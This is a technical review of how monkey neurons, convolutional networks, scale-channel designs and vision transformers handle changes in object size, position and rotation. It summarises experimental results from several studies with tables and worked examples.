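Researchers showed two monkeys pictures of ten objects, both in their original form and with changes in size, position or one of two kinds of rotation. They recorded from 127 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area critical for recognising objects. A linear readout learned to identify the objects from the neurons' responses to the original pictures, and the researchers tested it on responses to the transformed ones. For the larger changes, it was more accurate across size and position than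 across either kind of rotation. Its accuracy peaked 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared for changes in size, at 120 milliseconds for position, and later for both rotations, whose timing did not differ significantly.

The order is less firm than this summary suggests. The analysis used steps of 20 milliseconds, so size and position were only one step apart. When Ratan Murty and Arun measured how consistently individual neurons responded, instead of reading out the whole group, the differences in peak time were not significant. The order also varied between groups of objects:

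| Objects | Size | Position | Rotation in the plane | Rotation in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar animals | 120 ms | 140 ms | 160 ms | 180 ms |
| Four cars | 120 ms | 120 ms | 100 ms | 140 ms |
| Four dissimilar objects | 100 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms |

Rotation in depth came last in every group, but for cars rotation in the plane came first.

Changing the same number of pixels does not make two transformations equally difficult either. Doubling the size of the T changes 24 pixels but not the readout's answer, while turning it upside down changes only 8 pixels and reverses the answer. Ratan Murty and Arun therefore also measured tolerance in raw pixels, in a simulation of early visual cortex, and in the second layer of VGG16. None of these showed the pattern they had found in the neurons. A late convolutional layer did, with stronger tolerance to size and position than to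 rotation. The neurons' pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the images alone. However, the network comparison supports only the difference in strength, because this kind of network has no time course to compare with the neurons'.

### Choosing a baseline

A network's generalisation gradient is informative only when compared with that of a baseline trained and tested on the same pictures. Suppose a network's accuracy on a two-way choice falls from 95% at the trained size to 90% at half size. If the baseline is a linear readout of the pixels and its accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, the pictures were similar enough for almost any classifier to generalise, and we can learn little about how the network works from its flat gradient. If the baseline's accuracy falls to 55%, the network must be using something that a weighted sum of pixels cannot provide.

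Training accuracy is no use for this comparison. With thousands of pixels and only a few dozen pictures, a linear readout can usually separate the training pictures, whether or not its weights work for new ones.

Different baselines test different explanations. Raw pixels show how much of a response overlap alone can explain, and early layers show how much simple local features such as edges can explain. An untrained network of the same design shows what the architecture contributes before any learning. This contribution can be surprisingly large, since some untrained networks even contain units that respond to the number of dots in a picture. In the rat experiments, the untrained network did practically as well as the trained one with the two rendered objects, but clearly worse with the natural videos.

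A network that beats all three baselines may still rely on a shortcut, such as the road under a car, because a trained network can recognise roads at many sizes and a pixel readout may be unable to.

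## Size invariance built into the network

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which helps it handle changes in an object's position but not in its size. For example, a filter might cover three neighbouring pixels in a row and compute twice the middle value minus the other two. For a single white pixel (1) on a black background (0), the strongest response is 2, centred on the white pixel. If the white pixel moves ten places along the row, the response of 2 moves with it. But if the white area widens to two pixels, the strongest response drops to 1, and the network has no copy of the filter that is twice as wide.

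A CNN therefore needs to learn different filters for different sizes, as *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) points out. It can learn a second filter for the wider line, but only if that reduces its error on the training images.

### Objects that look larger in training than in testing

Engineers usually try to teach networks to tolerate changes in object size by varying that size through random cropping. With standard settings, software crops a random region covering between 8% and 100% of each training photograph and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. For testing, the software resizes the whole photograph until the shorter side is about 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 × 224. This tends to make objects larger in training than in testing, and Touvron and colleagues tested whether the mismatch lowers accuracy.

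Suppose a dog is 200 pixels long in a photograph 500 pixels square. In testing, the dog is 200 × 256 / 500 = 102 pixels long. In training, it is 90 pixels long if the region is the whole photograph and 179 if the region is half as wide. The smallest region would magnify the dog to 320 pixels, so only part of it would fit. In general, the ratio of the two sizes is

r_test / r_train = σ × 256/224

where σ is the width of the random region as a fraction of the photograph's width. The average σ is about 0.71, which gives the average ratio of roughly 0.80.

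If the mismatch matters, enlarging the test images should raise accuracy. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 224-pixel images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then tested it on images showing the same view with more or fewer pixels.

| Test resolution (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
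| Accuracy without further training | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 41.7% | 67.7% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 78.4% |

Without further training, accuracy was highest at 288 pixels, close to the 280 that would cancel a ratio of 0.80. A network trained at 160 pixels and tested at 224 did slightly better (77.3%) than the one trained and tested at 224.

Larger test images also contain more detail, which could explain the gain without any mismatch in size. Touvron and colleagues tested this by training another network on fixed-size crops, so that objects were no longer magnified at random. Its accuracy rose only from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, and fell to 71.7% at 384. Most of the original gain therefore came from the random cropping, though extra detail may account for some of it.

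The second row of the table shows the result of correcting a separate problem. At 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions, and the network averages each feature over all 49 before it chooses a label. At 64 pixels there are only 2 × 2 positions, so the averages are more extreme than those the final classifier was trained on. The share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rises from 1.2% to 11.9%.

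Touvron and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning, or training the finished network a little further, on images at the new resolution. They adjusted only the final classifier and the normalisation step before the averaging. The best result, 79.0% at 384 pixels, took about 152 hours of computing in total. Training at 384 pixels from the start took 349 hours and reached 78.2%.

Fine-tuning recovered about 12 of the 48 percentage points the network had lost at 64 pixels. Part of a falling gradient can therefore come from a mismatch in the last layers, even when earlier layers still respond usefully to small objects.

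The random crops showed objects at a wide range of sizes. In the example, the dog's test length of 102 pixels lies between its training lengths of 90 and 320. Yet the network was more accurate when test objects were closer to their typical training size, so random cropping had reduced the effect of size on accuracy without removing it.

### How a scale-channel network works

A scale-channel network has size invariance built in, whereas random cropping can only encourage it. The image is copied at several sizes, and the same network weights process each copy. Each copy and its processing form one channel. For each label, a final step takes the maximum or average of the channels' scores.

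The three-pixel filter shows why this helps. Suppose five channels hold copies ranging from a quarter of the original size to four times that size. When the line in a copy is narrower than a pixel, that pixel is proportionally dimmer. The table gives the filter's strongest response in each channel.

| Width of line | ¼ size | ½ size | Original | Double | 4 times | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
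| 1 pixel | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 pixels | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 pixels | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Each time the line doubles in width, the responses move one column to the left. The maximum stays at 2 until the line is 8 pixels wide, when even the smallest copy is too large for the filter.

Jansson and Lindeberg prove the general result. Let N be the shared network and S_s x the image x rescaled by a factor s, so that channel s outputs N(S_s x). If someone first enlarges the image by a factor t, the output of channel s becomes

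N(S_s S_t x) = N(S_st x)

When an image is enlarged by a factor t, the channel that rescales its input by s gives the output that channel st gave for the original image. With t = 2, for example, the half-size channel now gives the output that the original-size channel gave before. If there is a channel for every possible size, enlarging the image only moves the outputs between channels, so the channels together are equivariant to size. The maximum and average of the outputs stay the same, so a final step that takes either one makes the network invariant to size.

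The proof requires every channel to process its copy in the same way, but the copies have different numbers of pixels. Jansson and Lindeberg therefore gave every channel a region with the same number of pixels, taken from the centre of its copy. In an enlarged copy, this region covers only the middle of the original picture in fine detail, while in a shrunken copy it covers much more of the picture in less detail. They call this design "foveated", after the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision.

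### Training on digits of one size

Jansson and Lindeberg (2020), in *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, measured the gradients of several such networks. They trained each one on 50,000 handwritten digits of a single size, either 1, 2 or 4 times the original, and tested it on 10,000 others at 17 sizes from 1/2 to 8 times the original. The standard CNN had 8 convolutional layers, twice as many as the network inside each scale channel, so that it could take in the largest digits. The table gives accuracy after training on size 2. Guessing would give about 10%.

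| Test size | 1/2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN | 14.4% | 53.6% | 95.5% | 99.4% | 90.3% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Foveated channels, average | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 88.5% |
| Foveated channels, maximum | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| Foveated channels, learned combination | 9.5% | 46.7% | 94.8% | 99.4% | 89.4% | 39.8% | 13.1% |
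| Whole-image channels, maximum | 91.9% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 93.1% | 41.5% |

The standard CNN tolerated a size change of about 1.4 times in either direction, but its performance fell quickly beyond that. CNNs trained on size 1 or 4 had similar curves, centred on their own training sizes. For the foveated networks with a maximum or average, training size changed performance by less than 0.2 percentage points at any test size from 1 to 4.

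The fourth network shows how much generalisation depends on the final step. It also applied shared weights to rescaled copies, but an extra layer learned how to combine the channels. When all the training digits are the same size, training doesn't constrain the weights this layer gives to channels useful only for other sizes. The network generalised no better than the standard CNN, and adding more channels made it worse. The layer could have learned to average the channels by weighting them equally, but training on a single size did not favour this solution.

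Jansson and Lindeberg also checked which channels contributed most to each answer. In the networks that combined channels by maximum or average, the size of the most influential channel's region grew in proportion to the digit. In those with a learned combination, the contributions stayed biased towards the digit size used in training. The proportional growth is stronger evidence for the mechanism than accuracy alone, because it shows the responses moving along the channels as the proof implies.

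### Where the invariance breaks down

The proof assumes infinitely many channels, but a real network has only a few, covering a limited range of sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg varied this range while keeping the training size fixed at 2. As they added channels for smaller and larger sizes, the flat part of the gradient widened, even though the training images stayed the same.

The ends of the range can affect the output even when the object's size is well within it, because rescaling an image can move a strong response into or out of the range. This is why the average in the line example changes slightly. Jansson and Lindeberg recommend adding channels on both sides of the training size and training the network from scratch, so that it can learn to suppress its responses to copies that are much too large or too small.

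The spacing between channels also affects accuracy. If each channel's size is twice the previous one's, the match is exact only when the object grows by a factor of 2, 4 or another power of 2. With five channels spaced this way, the network that used the maximum was 99.2% accurate on digits of sizes 2 and 4, but 97.5% accurate at size 2.8, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. This drop would not have shown up in tests that used only doublings of size. With nine channels spaced by a factor of about 1.4, accuracy was 99.3% at all three sizes.

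The collapse at size 8 happens because the image borders cut off part of the digit. The test images were 112 pixels wide, and digits larger than about 5.7 times the original size usually did not fit. No choice of channel can restore the missing part.

Partial views also made the network in the last row of the table less accurate at new sizes, especially large ones. This network searched the whole of each rescaled copy and took the strongest response anywhere. An enlarged copy contains many close-ups of parts of a digit, which a single-size training set never contained, and one of these can produce a high score for the wrong label.

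The third limit is lost resolution. Jansson and Lindeberg tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide in which the object nearly fills the frame. Halving the size removes detail from an image that has little to begin with, while doubling it pushes parts of the object out of view. After training at the original size, the standard CNN was about 40% accurate at half size and 30% at double size. The foveated networks with a maximum or average reached more than 70% at half size and about 50% at double size, but their gradients were no longer flat.

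These results suggest that a network can't be invariant over every size found in natural photographs. Jansson and Lindeberg doubt that full invariance to size differences of a factor of 100 or more is practical, because a very distant object and a very close one differ so much in visible detail that recognising them may require different strategies.

### Rescaling the filters instead of the image

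For an ideal image without pixels, applying a filter to a half-size copy is equivalent to applying a filter twice as wide to the original. Gaussian derivative networks vary the filter width rather than the image size. In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) build every filter from a few fixed shapes, which measure how quickly brightness changes in different directions after blurring. The amount of blur, σ, sets the width of the filter. Training adjusts only the weight given to each shape. All channels share these weights, but each uses a different σ, typically about 1.4 times that of the previous channel.

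Enlarging an image makes its edges more gradual, so the network must rescale its responses as well as widen its filters. If brightness rises from 0 to 1 over 10 pixels, the slope is 0.1 per pixel. In an image twice as large, the same rise takes 20 pixels and the slope is 0.05. The network multiplies each slope by σ, which is also twice as large in the matching channel. The response stays the same because 0.05 × 2σ equals 0.1 × σ. The network multiplies measures of how quickly the slope changes by σ².

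The rest of the design has to preserve this match. Perzanowski and Lindeberg leave out the step in which most CNNs discard pixels between layers, and the fully connected layers at the end. In their first experiments the objects were always in the centre, so they could take the network's output from the central pixel. For objects elsewhere in the image, they added a step that takes the strongest response over all positions.

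They needed this step for the traffic signs and aerial photographs in the test sets from *Just a Matter of Scale?*. The sets contain 16 kinds of traffic sign and 9 kinds of object photographed from above, each at 48 sizes from 17 to 64 pixels. The objects appear at random positions, with their backgrounds, in images 64 pixels wide. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) explain that all the copies were made by shrinking larger pictures, so the larger sizes don't consist of stretched pixels.

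The Gaussian derivative networks generalised across size better than any network previously reported on these sets. But each set has only 25 training examples per category, or 400 traffic signs in total. A network with built-in invariance has an advantage when examples are scarce. In Jansson and Lindeberg's experiments, foveated networks also performed best with small training sets when those sets covered every test size. A better result on the traffic signs may therefore partly reflect more efficient learning.

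### Seeing an unfamiliar letter once

People seem to need far fewer examples than any of these networks. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, briefly showed Korean letters to people unfamiliar with them and tested whether they could recognise a letter at a different size. One exposure was enough for substantial invariance to size. Tolerance to changes in position was more limited and depended on the letter's size and where it appeared.

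The design of an ordinary CNN helps it handle changes in position but not changes in size. Han and colleagues argued that models of human vision should include built-in scale channels and sharper detail in the centre of view than at the edges. Jansson and Lindeberg's foveated networks have both features.

The experiment cannot show that human invariance is innate. The letters were new, but the participants had spent their lives seeing objects at different distances and could have learned a general way of handling changes in size. The comparison with the digit experiments is also limited, because recognising a letter just seen is a different task from assigning ten labels after training on 50,000 examples. The experiment does make it unlikely that people simply store each object at each size, because the participants had seen these letters at only one size.

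### How far the results apply to newer models

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and combine information between them. The model applies the same weights to every patch, but the patches have a fixed size in pixels. An object that doubles in width and height covers about four times as many patches, each showing a smaller part of it. The standard design therefore has no built-in size invariance either, and the model has to learn any tolerance to size changes from its training images.

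Large training sets help, but probably don't make a network fully invariant to size. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned a convolutional network trained on 940 million internet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 85.4% at its original training resolution of 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320 pixels after fine-tuning. Some of that gain may have come from the extra detail in the larger images.

Two more recent studies tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often use a transformer to process them. In *CIVET* (2025), small objects lowered accuracy in most cases for every model tested. The effect was large enough that the remaining experiments used only regular-sized objects.

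*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) measured how 12 models' numerical estimates about an object changed when the researchers rescaled its image. Enlarging the object by a factor of 1.4 left the typical estimate unchanged in all 12 models, and accuracy moved by no more than 2 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.6 of its size reduced accuracy in five models, by 2.6 to 6.1 points. Shrinking was the larger change, by a factor of about 1.7, and it also removes detail, so the losses may come more from poor resolution than from unfamiliar size. Because the task was estimation, the results are only indirect evidence about recognition. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

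These losses are tiny compared with that of the standard CNN in the digit experiments, whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 53.6% when digits shrank by half. Internet photographs probably show most everyday objects at many sizes, so a half-size test rarely takes a model trained on them outside its training range. The smaller losses therefore do not mean that newer designs extrapolate better. The digit results are a better guide when a model is trained on images from equipment with a fixed magnification, such as a microscope or a satellite camera, and then used on images from a different instrument.

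## Invariance learned from examples

A network without built-in size invariance has to learn any tolerance to size from its training images. Engineers can collect photographs in which the objects vary in size, or use data augmentation, which transforms the training images with software, for example by random cropping. Jansson and Lindeberg's standard CNN did well on digits of the sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, so it had not learned to handle size in general.

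Within the range of sizes it was trained on, a network might use the same features for cars of every size, or separate features for small and large cars. More pictures of cars won't show which it does, but pictures of another category might. Suppose we train a network on cars at many sizes but boats at only one, then test it on small boats. It should label them correctly if it represents all objects the same way at every size, whereas having learned only what small cars look like would not help it.

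### Training with only some categories transformed

Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) ran this held-out category test with 12 transformations in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*. The paper is a retitled version of the one by Zaidi and colleagues that separates robustness from invariance. They trained a modified AlexNet to recognise 388 people from more than 50,000 photographs of faces. For each network, they picked one transformation and a number of people. During training, photographs of those people appeared transformed half of the time, while photographs of everyone else were never transformed. They then tested the network on transformed photographs of both groups. It always had to choose among all 388 people, so the results were comparable however many people they had picked.

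Two of the transformations altered colour and two added noise. Five were filters, including blur and a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad patches of light and dark. The other three were geometric: rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and thinning, which halved the width of the image. None of the transformations changed overall size, though thinning came close.

The researchers also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, but with only four transformations: blur, high-pass filtering and the two kinds of noise. ImageNet photographs already show objects at different sizes and angles and in different colours, so the researchers could not keep such changes out of the untransformed categories. A held-out category test using size as the transformation would have the same problem unless the size of every object in the pictures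 was controlled.

As more categories appeared transformed in training, the networks became more accurate on transformed images of the other categories. For colour, a few transformed categories were enough, perhaps because the networks tolerated colour changes fairly well without special training. The networks also generalised well to the other categories for blur and the other filters, but far less for rotation and thinning.

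Jang and colleagues do not establish the reason for this difference. One possibility is that blur changes every small patch of an image in much the same way, so an early filter that works on blurred edges is useful for every face. Rotation moves the eyes, nose and mouth to new places, so the network may have to relearn how they fit together.

### The transformation as a clue

The networks classified transformed images from the transformed categories with almost 100% accuracy when the number of these categories was close to one, and their accuracy fell as the researchers added more.

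The likely explanation is a shortcut. If only one person's photographs appear upside down in training, the network can label every upside-down photograph as that person without using the face. If ten people's photographs appear upside down, the orientation still narrows the choice from 388 people to 10. The errors fit this explanation, because the networks mostly mistook transformed photographs of other people for someone they had seen transformed in training.

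This makes a failure on the held-out categories harder to interpret. The network might lack invariance, or it might have learned that an upside-down face belongs to somebody else. A network with fully invariant features could not tell that a photograph was upside down, so it could not use orientation as a clue to identity. When few categories are transformed, that clue is useful, and training may therefore favour features that are not invariant. The clue becomes less useful as more categories are transformed, and useless once all of them are.

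### Invariance in individual units

Invariance guarantees robustness on the held-out categories. If a network labels an image correctly and its internal activity is identical for a transformed copy, it must label the copy correctly too. But Jang and colleagues caution that a network could be robust on these categories without being invariant, so they measured the activity of individual units in the second-to-last layer.

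If a unit's activity is a for the original image and b for the transformed one, its invariance for that image is

h = 1 − |b − a| / (b + a)

A unit with activities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 1 − 0.2/1.4 = 0.86. If its activity drops from 0.8 to 0.1, it scores 0.22, and if it drops to zero, it scores zero. The unit's invariance coefficient is its average score over all test images that activate it, in either form.

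The average leaves out images for which the unit is inactive, because a unit that does not respond to either version is perfectly invariant but contributes nothing. To check their threshold for counting a unit as active, the researchers switched off every inactive unit for each image, which was 80 to 90% of them. Overall accuracy fell by less than 1%. Switching off the active units instead made accuracy very low.

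The invariance coefficient rose as more categories were transformed in training. It was nearly the same for transformed and held-out categories, unless only a few categories were transformed. It rose about twice as much for local changes such as blur as for geometric ones. Networks with higher coefficients were more accurate on the held-out categories. Accuracy on the transformed categories did not depend on the coefficient, and could be high even when a network had almost no invariance.

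Given these results, networks probably develop shared features when they are trained on many blurred categories, but not when they are trained on only a few. Invariance and accuracy on new categories both increase with the number of transformed categories, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change a network's invariance directly to see whether its accuracy also changed.

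### A digit with one missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, rotated handwritten digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on all of them except the upright version of one digit, such as 5. A perceptron (a simple network without convolutions), a convolutional network and a small vision transformer all did well on new images of the poses they had seen. All three were considerably less accurate on upright 5s, even though they had seen the other nine digits upright and 5s at the seven other angles. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

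Using more angles helped, and with enough of them the networks labelled the missing pose correctly. Perin and Deny's theory suggests that they did so by relying on resemblance between images rather than by learning about rotation. The theory covers infinitely wide networks, for which training is equivalent to kernel regression. This method labels a new image by comparing it with the training images, using a measure of similarity that the architecture fixes in advance.

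An upright 5 resembles a 5 tilted by 45 degrees, but it also resembles an upright 3 or 6, and those similarities bias the network towards the wrong label. With 36 angles, the nearest 5 is tilted by only 10 degrees and is a much better match. In the theory, the network succeeds when neighbouring poses are close together and the categories are far apart. Seeing other digits at every angle doesn't teach it a general rule about rotation.

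Real networks have finite width, and their measure of similarity changes during training. The theory still matched the behaviour of ordinary networks in all of Perin and Deny's experiments, which used only digits.

The same reasoning applies to size. If an engineer trains the network on boats 90 and 110 pixels long but leaves out boats of 100 pixels, success on the missing size is weak evidence of invariance. The gap has to be wide enough that resemblance to the neighbouring sizes cannot explain the network's success.

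### Rare categories

In most real datasets, some categories have thousands of examples and others only a handful. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) asked whether networks apply what they learn from the common categories to the rare ones. They used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 categories, of which the largest had 4,828 training images and the smallest 5. In one version they rotated every image by a random angle, in another they changed the brightness of the background, and in a third they changed the thickness of the strokes.

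They measured invariance by how much the network's probabilities changed when they transformed a test image. If p and q are the probabilities of each label before and after, the change is

D = Σ p log(p/q)

This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the label probabilities stay the same. If the probabilities of two labels go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.23.

For all three transformations, the networks were less invariant on rarer categories. Rotating a common character could leave a network's output nearly unaffected, while rotating a rare one changed its prediction. Showing the rare characters more often during training reduced the difference but did not remove it, probably because this repeated the same few rotated copies. Zhou and colleagues also built datasets in which every category had the same number of original characters but the larger categories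 had more transformed versions of each. The networks were again less invariant on the smaller categories, so the main cause was a lack of variety in the transformations rather than a shortage of original characters.

If the networks had learned one general way of handling rotation, it should have worked for rare characters too. To improve performance on rare categories, Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the transformations in the dataset without using the labels, then used it to create new versions of the rare images. Accuracy, averaged equally over the categories, rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. On photographs of German traffic signs, it rose from 64.5% to 75.2%.

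The method did not improve results on a dataset of 8,142 species. The researchers did not try it with rotation because they knew of no network of this kind that had learned to rotate images.

### The same answer from different pixels

All these tests cover categories or poses with little or no transformed training data. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) instead examined networks trained on every category at every angle. They trained small perceptrons on 10,000 handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, leaving out 9 because it looks like a 6 when upside down.

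The study compared three kinds of network. The first learned from the rotated digits alone. The second had rotation invariance built in through weight-tying. Its first layer applied the same weights at all four orientations and combined the results, much as a scale-channel network does for size. The third had no built-in invariance but was penalised during training for giving different outputs to an image and its rotated copy.

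Moskalev and colleagues measured invariance at three levels. The probability error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's label probabilities before and after rotation. The logit error is half the squared distance between the logits before and after rotation, where logits are the output activities that softmax turns into probabilities. The logit error is stricter because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the logits for two labels rise from 4 and 0 to 9 and 5, the probabilities stay the same, so the probability error is zero, but the logit error is (5² + 5²)/2 = 25.

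The third measure, saliency similarity, compares which parts of the image most influence the network's answer before and after rotation. The researchers mapped the most influential pixels in each digit and in its rotated copy, turned the second map back, and calculated how well the two maps matched. A score of 1 means that the same parts of the digit mattered at both angles.

| Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Probability error | Saliency similarity |
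|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated training images only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Weight-tying | 94.6% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Invariance penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The network trained only on rotated images was almost as accurate as the one with weight-tying, but it relied on largely different parts of a digit at each angle. The activations for different rotations of one digit could also lie far apart in the second-to-last layer, although they all stayed within the region for the right label. Sideways shifts of the image had a similar but weaker effect, with an accuracy of 96.2% and a saliency similarity of 0.57.

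The score of 0.17 may exaggerate how different the features are. The maps kept only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum influence, so the score can fall sharply if the most influential spot moves by a few pixels. But the logit error, which does not depend on these maps, was also high.

The learned invariance was also fragile. Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing and measured the probability error again. The error grew quickly after even a slight change for the network trained only on rotated digits, but stayed low for the other two networks.

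### Why the penalty costs accuracy

The researchers adjusted the strength of the penalty until saliency similarity reached 0.95, so the informative result is how much the penalty reduced accuracy, which was 6.1 percentage points for rotation and 3.1 for shifts.

An image of two pixels and a transformation that swaps them show how the loss can arise. Suppose the network multiplies the pixels by weights of 3 and 1 and adds the results, so its output is 3 for the image (1, 0) and 1 for the swapped image (0, 1). Training on the penalty alone moves both weights to 2. The output is then 2 for both images, but it no longer depends on the difference between the two pixels. The largest possible output for an input of length 1 also falls, from √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 to √(2² + 2²) = 2.83.

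Weight-tying avoids this loss. If the network keeps its weights of 3 and 1, applies them to both versions of the image and takes the maximum, its output is 3 whichever version it receives.

Moskalev and colleagues prove a general form of the result for networks that only multiply and add. Write W for the network's table of weights, x for an image and gx for its transformed copy. The logit error is then

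½ |W(x − gx)|²

Training can reduce the gap between a network's outputs for an image x and its rotated copy gx by shrinking the network's response to the difference x − gx. Shrinking this response provably never increases the network's maximum sensitivity, the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. With thousands of digit images, the differences between originals and rotated copies point in many directions, and some of these probably also help to tell one digit from another.

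The proof covers only the penalty, but real training also optimises for correct labels, which can raise sensitivity again. Moskalev and colleagues therefore measured sensitivity in the trained perceptrons. It was considerably lower with the penalty than without it, for rotations and shifts and for three versions of the penalty.

The perceptrons had only about 230,000 weights and treated every pixel separately. The experiments did not include larger convolutional networks trained on photographs, which might share more of their features between angles.

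### New categories of object

Some convolutional networks carry a learned invariance over to categories they have never seen. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on computer-drawn objects from 10 categories, such as buses, bottles and tables. They trained separate copies of one network to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. The copies were trained on changes in size, rotation, position, brightness, contrast or viewpoint, except for one trained on unchanged pictures. The researchers then tested the copies on 10 new categories and on grey photographs of real objects from another dataset, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

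| Training and test | Size | Rotation | Position | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed in training, new drawn categories | 95.1% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 82.7% |
| Unchanged in training, new drawn categories | 50.7% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Transformed in training, photographs | 92.9% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 66.7% |

Seven networks trained to label objects gave similar results. Biscione and Bowers showed each network a picture of an object from a new category and checked which of five other pictures had the most similar embedding. The networks picked out the same object about 90% of the time for most transformations and about 70% for viewpoint, compared with 20% for guessing. Training on five objects per category, 50 in total, worked as well as training on 500 per category, although the software transformed each object in many ways. Training on one transformation did not improve performance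 on another, except between brightness and contrast.

This seems to contradict the poor transfer of rotation in the studies by Jang and colleagues and by Perin and Deny, but a difference in design may explain the discrepancy. Biscione and Bowers transformed every training category, so a rotated picture gave no clue about its label. In the other two studies, the missing combination looked like evidence for a different answer, because in training upside-down faces always belonged to other people and upright digits were never 5s. Biscione and Bowers also compared embeddings instead of testing which label the networks chose.

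This test was chosen deliberately, because a network has to train on a new category to label it, and Biscione and Bowers warn that this further training could erase the invariance. A network that is invariant to size after its first training may therefore lose that invariance when an engineer adapts it to a new task with objects of a single size.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure the similarity of embeddings. *Learning robust visual representations* reports that the activity of convolutional networks trained to label objects is not robust even to the transformations used in data augmentation. Biscione and Bowers, who measured the angle between embeddings, argue that related work found low similarity because it used straight-line distance, which underestimates invariance to size. For example, if enlarging an object doubles the activity of every unit, the angle between the two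 embeddings is zero, but the distance can be large.

Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, used straight-line distance and still found good transfer to new objects. They pasted photographs of objects onto natural backgrounds and trained a separate network on each of 18 transformations. Their sensitivity score is the distance between the embeddings of two versions of the same object, divided by the average distance between any two images, so a score of 0 means complete invariance.

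Networks trained with transformations had an average score of 0.14 on the objects used in training and 0.15 on new objects, compared with 0.42 on new objects for networks trained without transformations. On random patterns of pixels, the scores were 0.57 for networks trained with transformations and 0.68 for those trained without. On ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, they were 0.37 and 0.44. The networks trained with transformations therefore lost most of their advantage on images that looked very different from those in training.

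Speicher and colleagues also found that networks become invariant to information that is irrelevant to their training task, which can hurt performance on later tasks that need it. They pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to label the photographs. When they trained a linear readout on the network's features to identify the pasted objects, accuracy was 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A readout from a network trained on the same photographs without pasted objects reached 56%. Similarly, a network that has learned to ignore apparent size could be a poor starting point for a task that involves judging how large something looks.

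### Variation in the photographs and variation from software

When a network is trained on photographs with random cropping, the sizes of the objects it sees vary because of both the photographs and the cropping. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tried to separate these two effects. They first trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with different components of the standard random-crop augmentation, which changes both the size and position of objects.

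| Augmentation during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.49% |
| Random size, always centred | 67.84% |
| Fixed size, random position | 67.93% |
| Shift by up to 30% | 69.14% |
| Shift by up to 30% and random size | 69.30% |
| Standard random crop | 70.05% |

Shifting the images accounted for most of the benefit, which is surprising because convolutional layers already handle shifts fairly well. Randomly resizing the images as well raised accuracy by only 0.16 points.

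The distribution of sizes still mattered. When the researchers kept the range of crops the same but made small crops much more common, so that objects usually appeared greatly enlarged, accuracy fell to 63.74%, about the same as with no augmentation. The change widened the mismatch between training and test sizes that Touvron and colleagues had described. Random cropping also lowered accuracy on about 12% of the categories, by up to 22 percentage points.

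Bouchacourt and colleagues then measured how far an image's embedding moved when they transformed the image, relative to the distance between the embeddings of two random images. Training increased invariance to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, almost as much without augmentation as with it. It reduced invariance to rotation. They concluded that invariance comes mainly from variation in the photographs and that augmentation adds only a little. A vision transformer gave similar results.

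The evidence for this conclusion is weak for size, because average invariance to enlargement was the same in trained and untrained networks, and augmentation barely raised it. The comparison with untrained networks is also hard to interpret, since Kvinge and colleagues found that random weights can produce high invariance scores. Bouchacourt and colleagues themselves describe the role of size as unclear.

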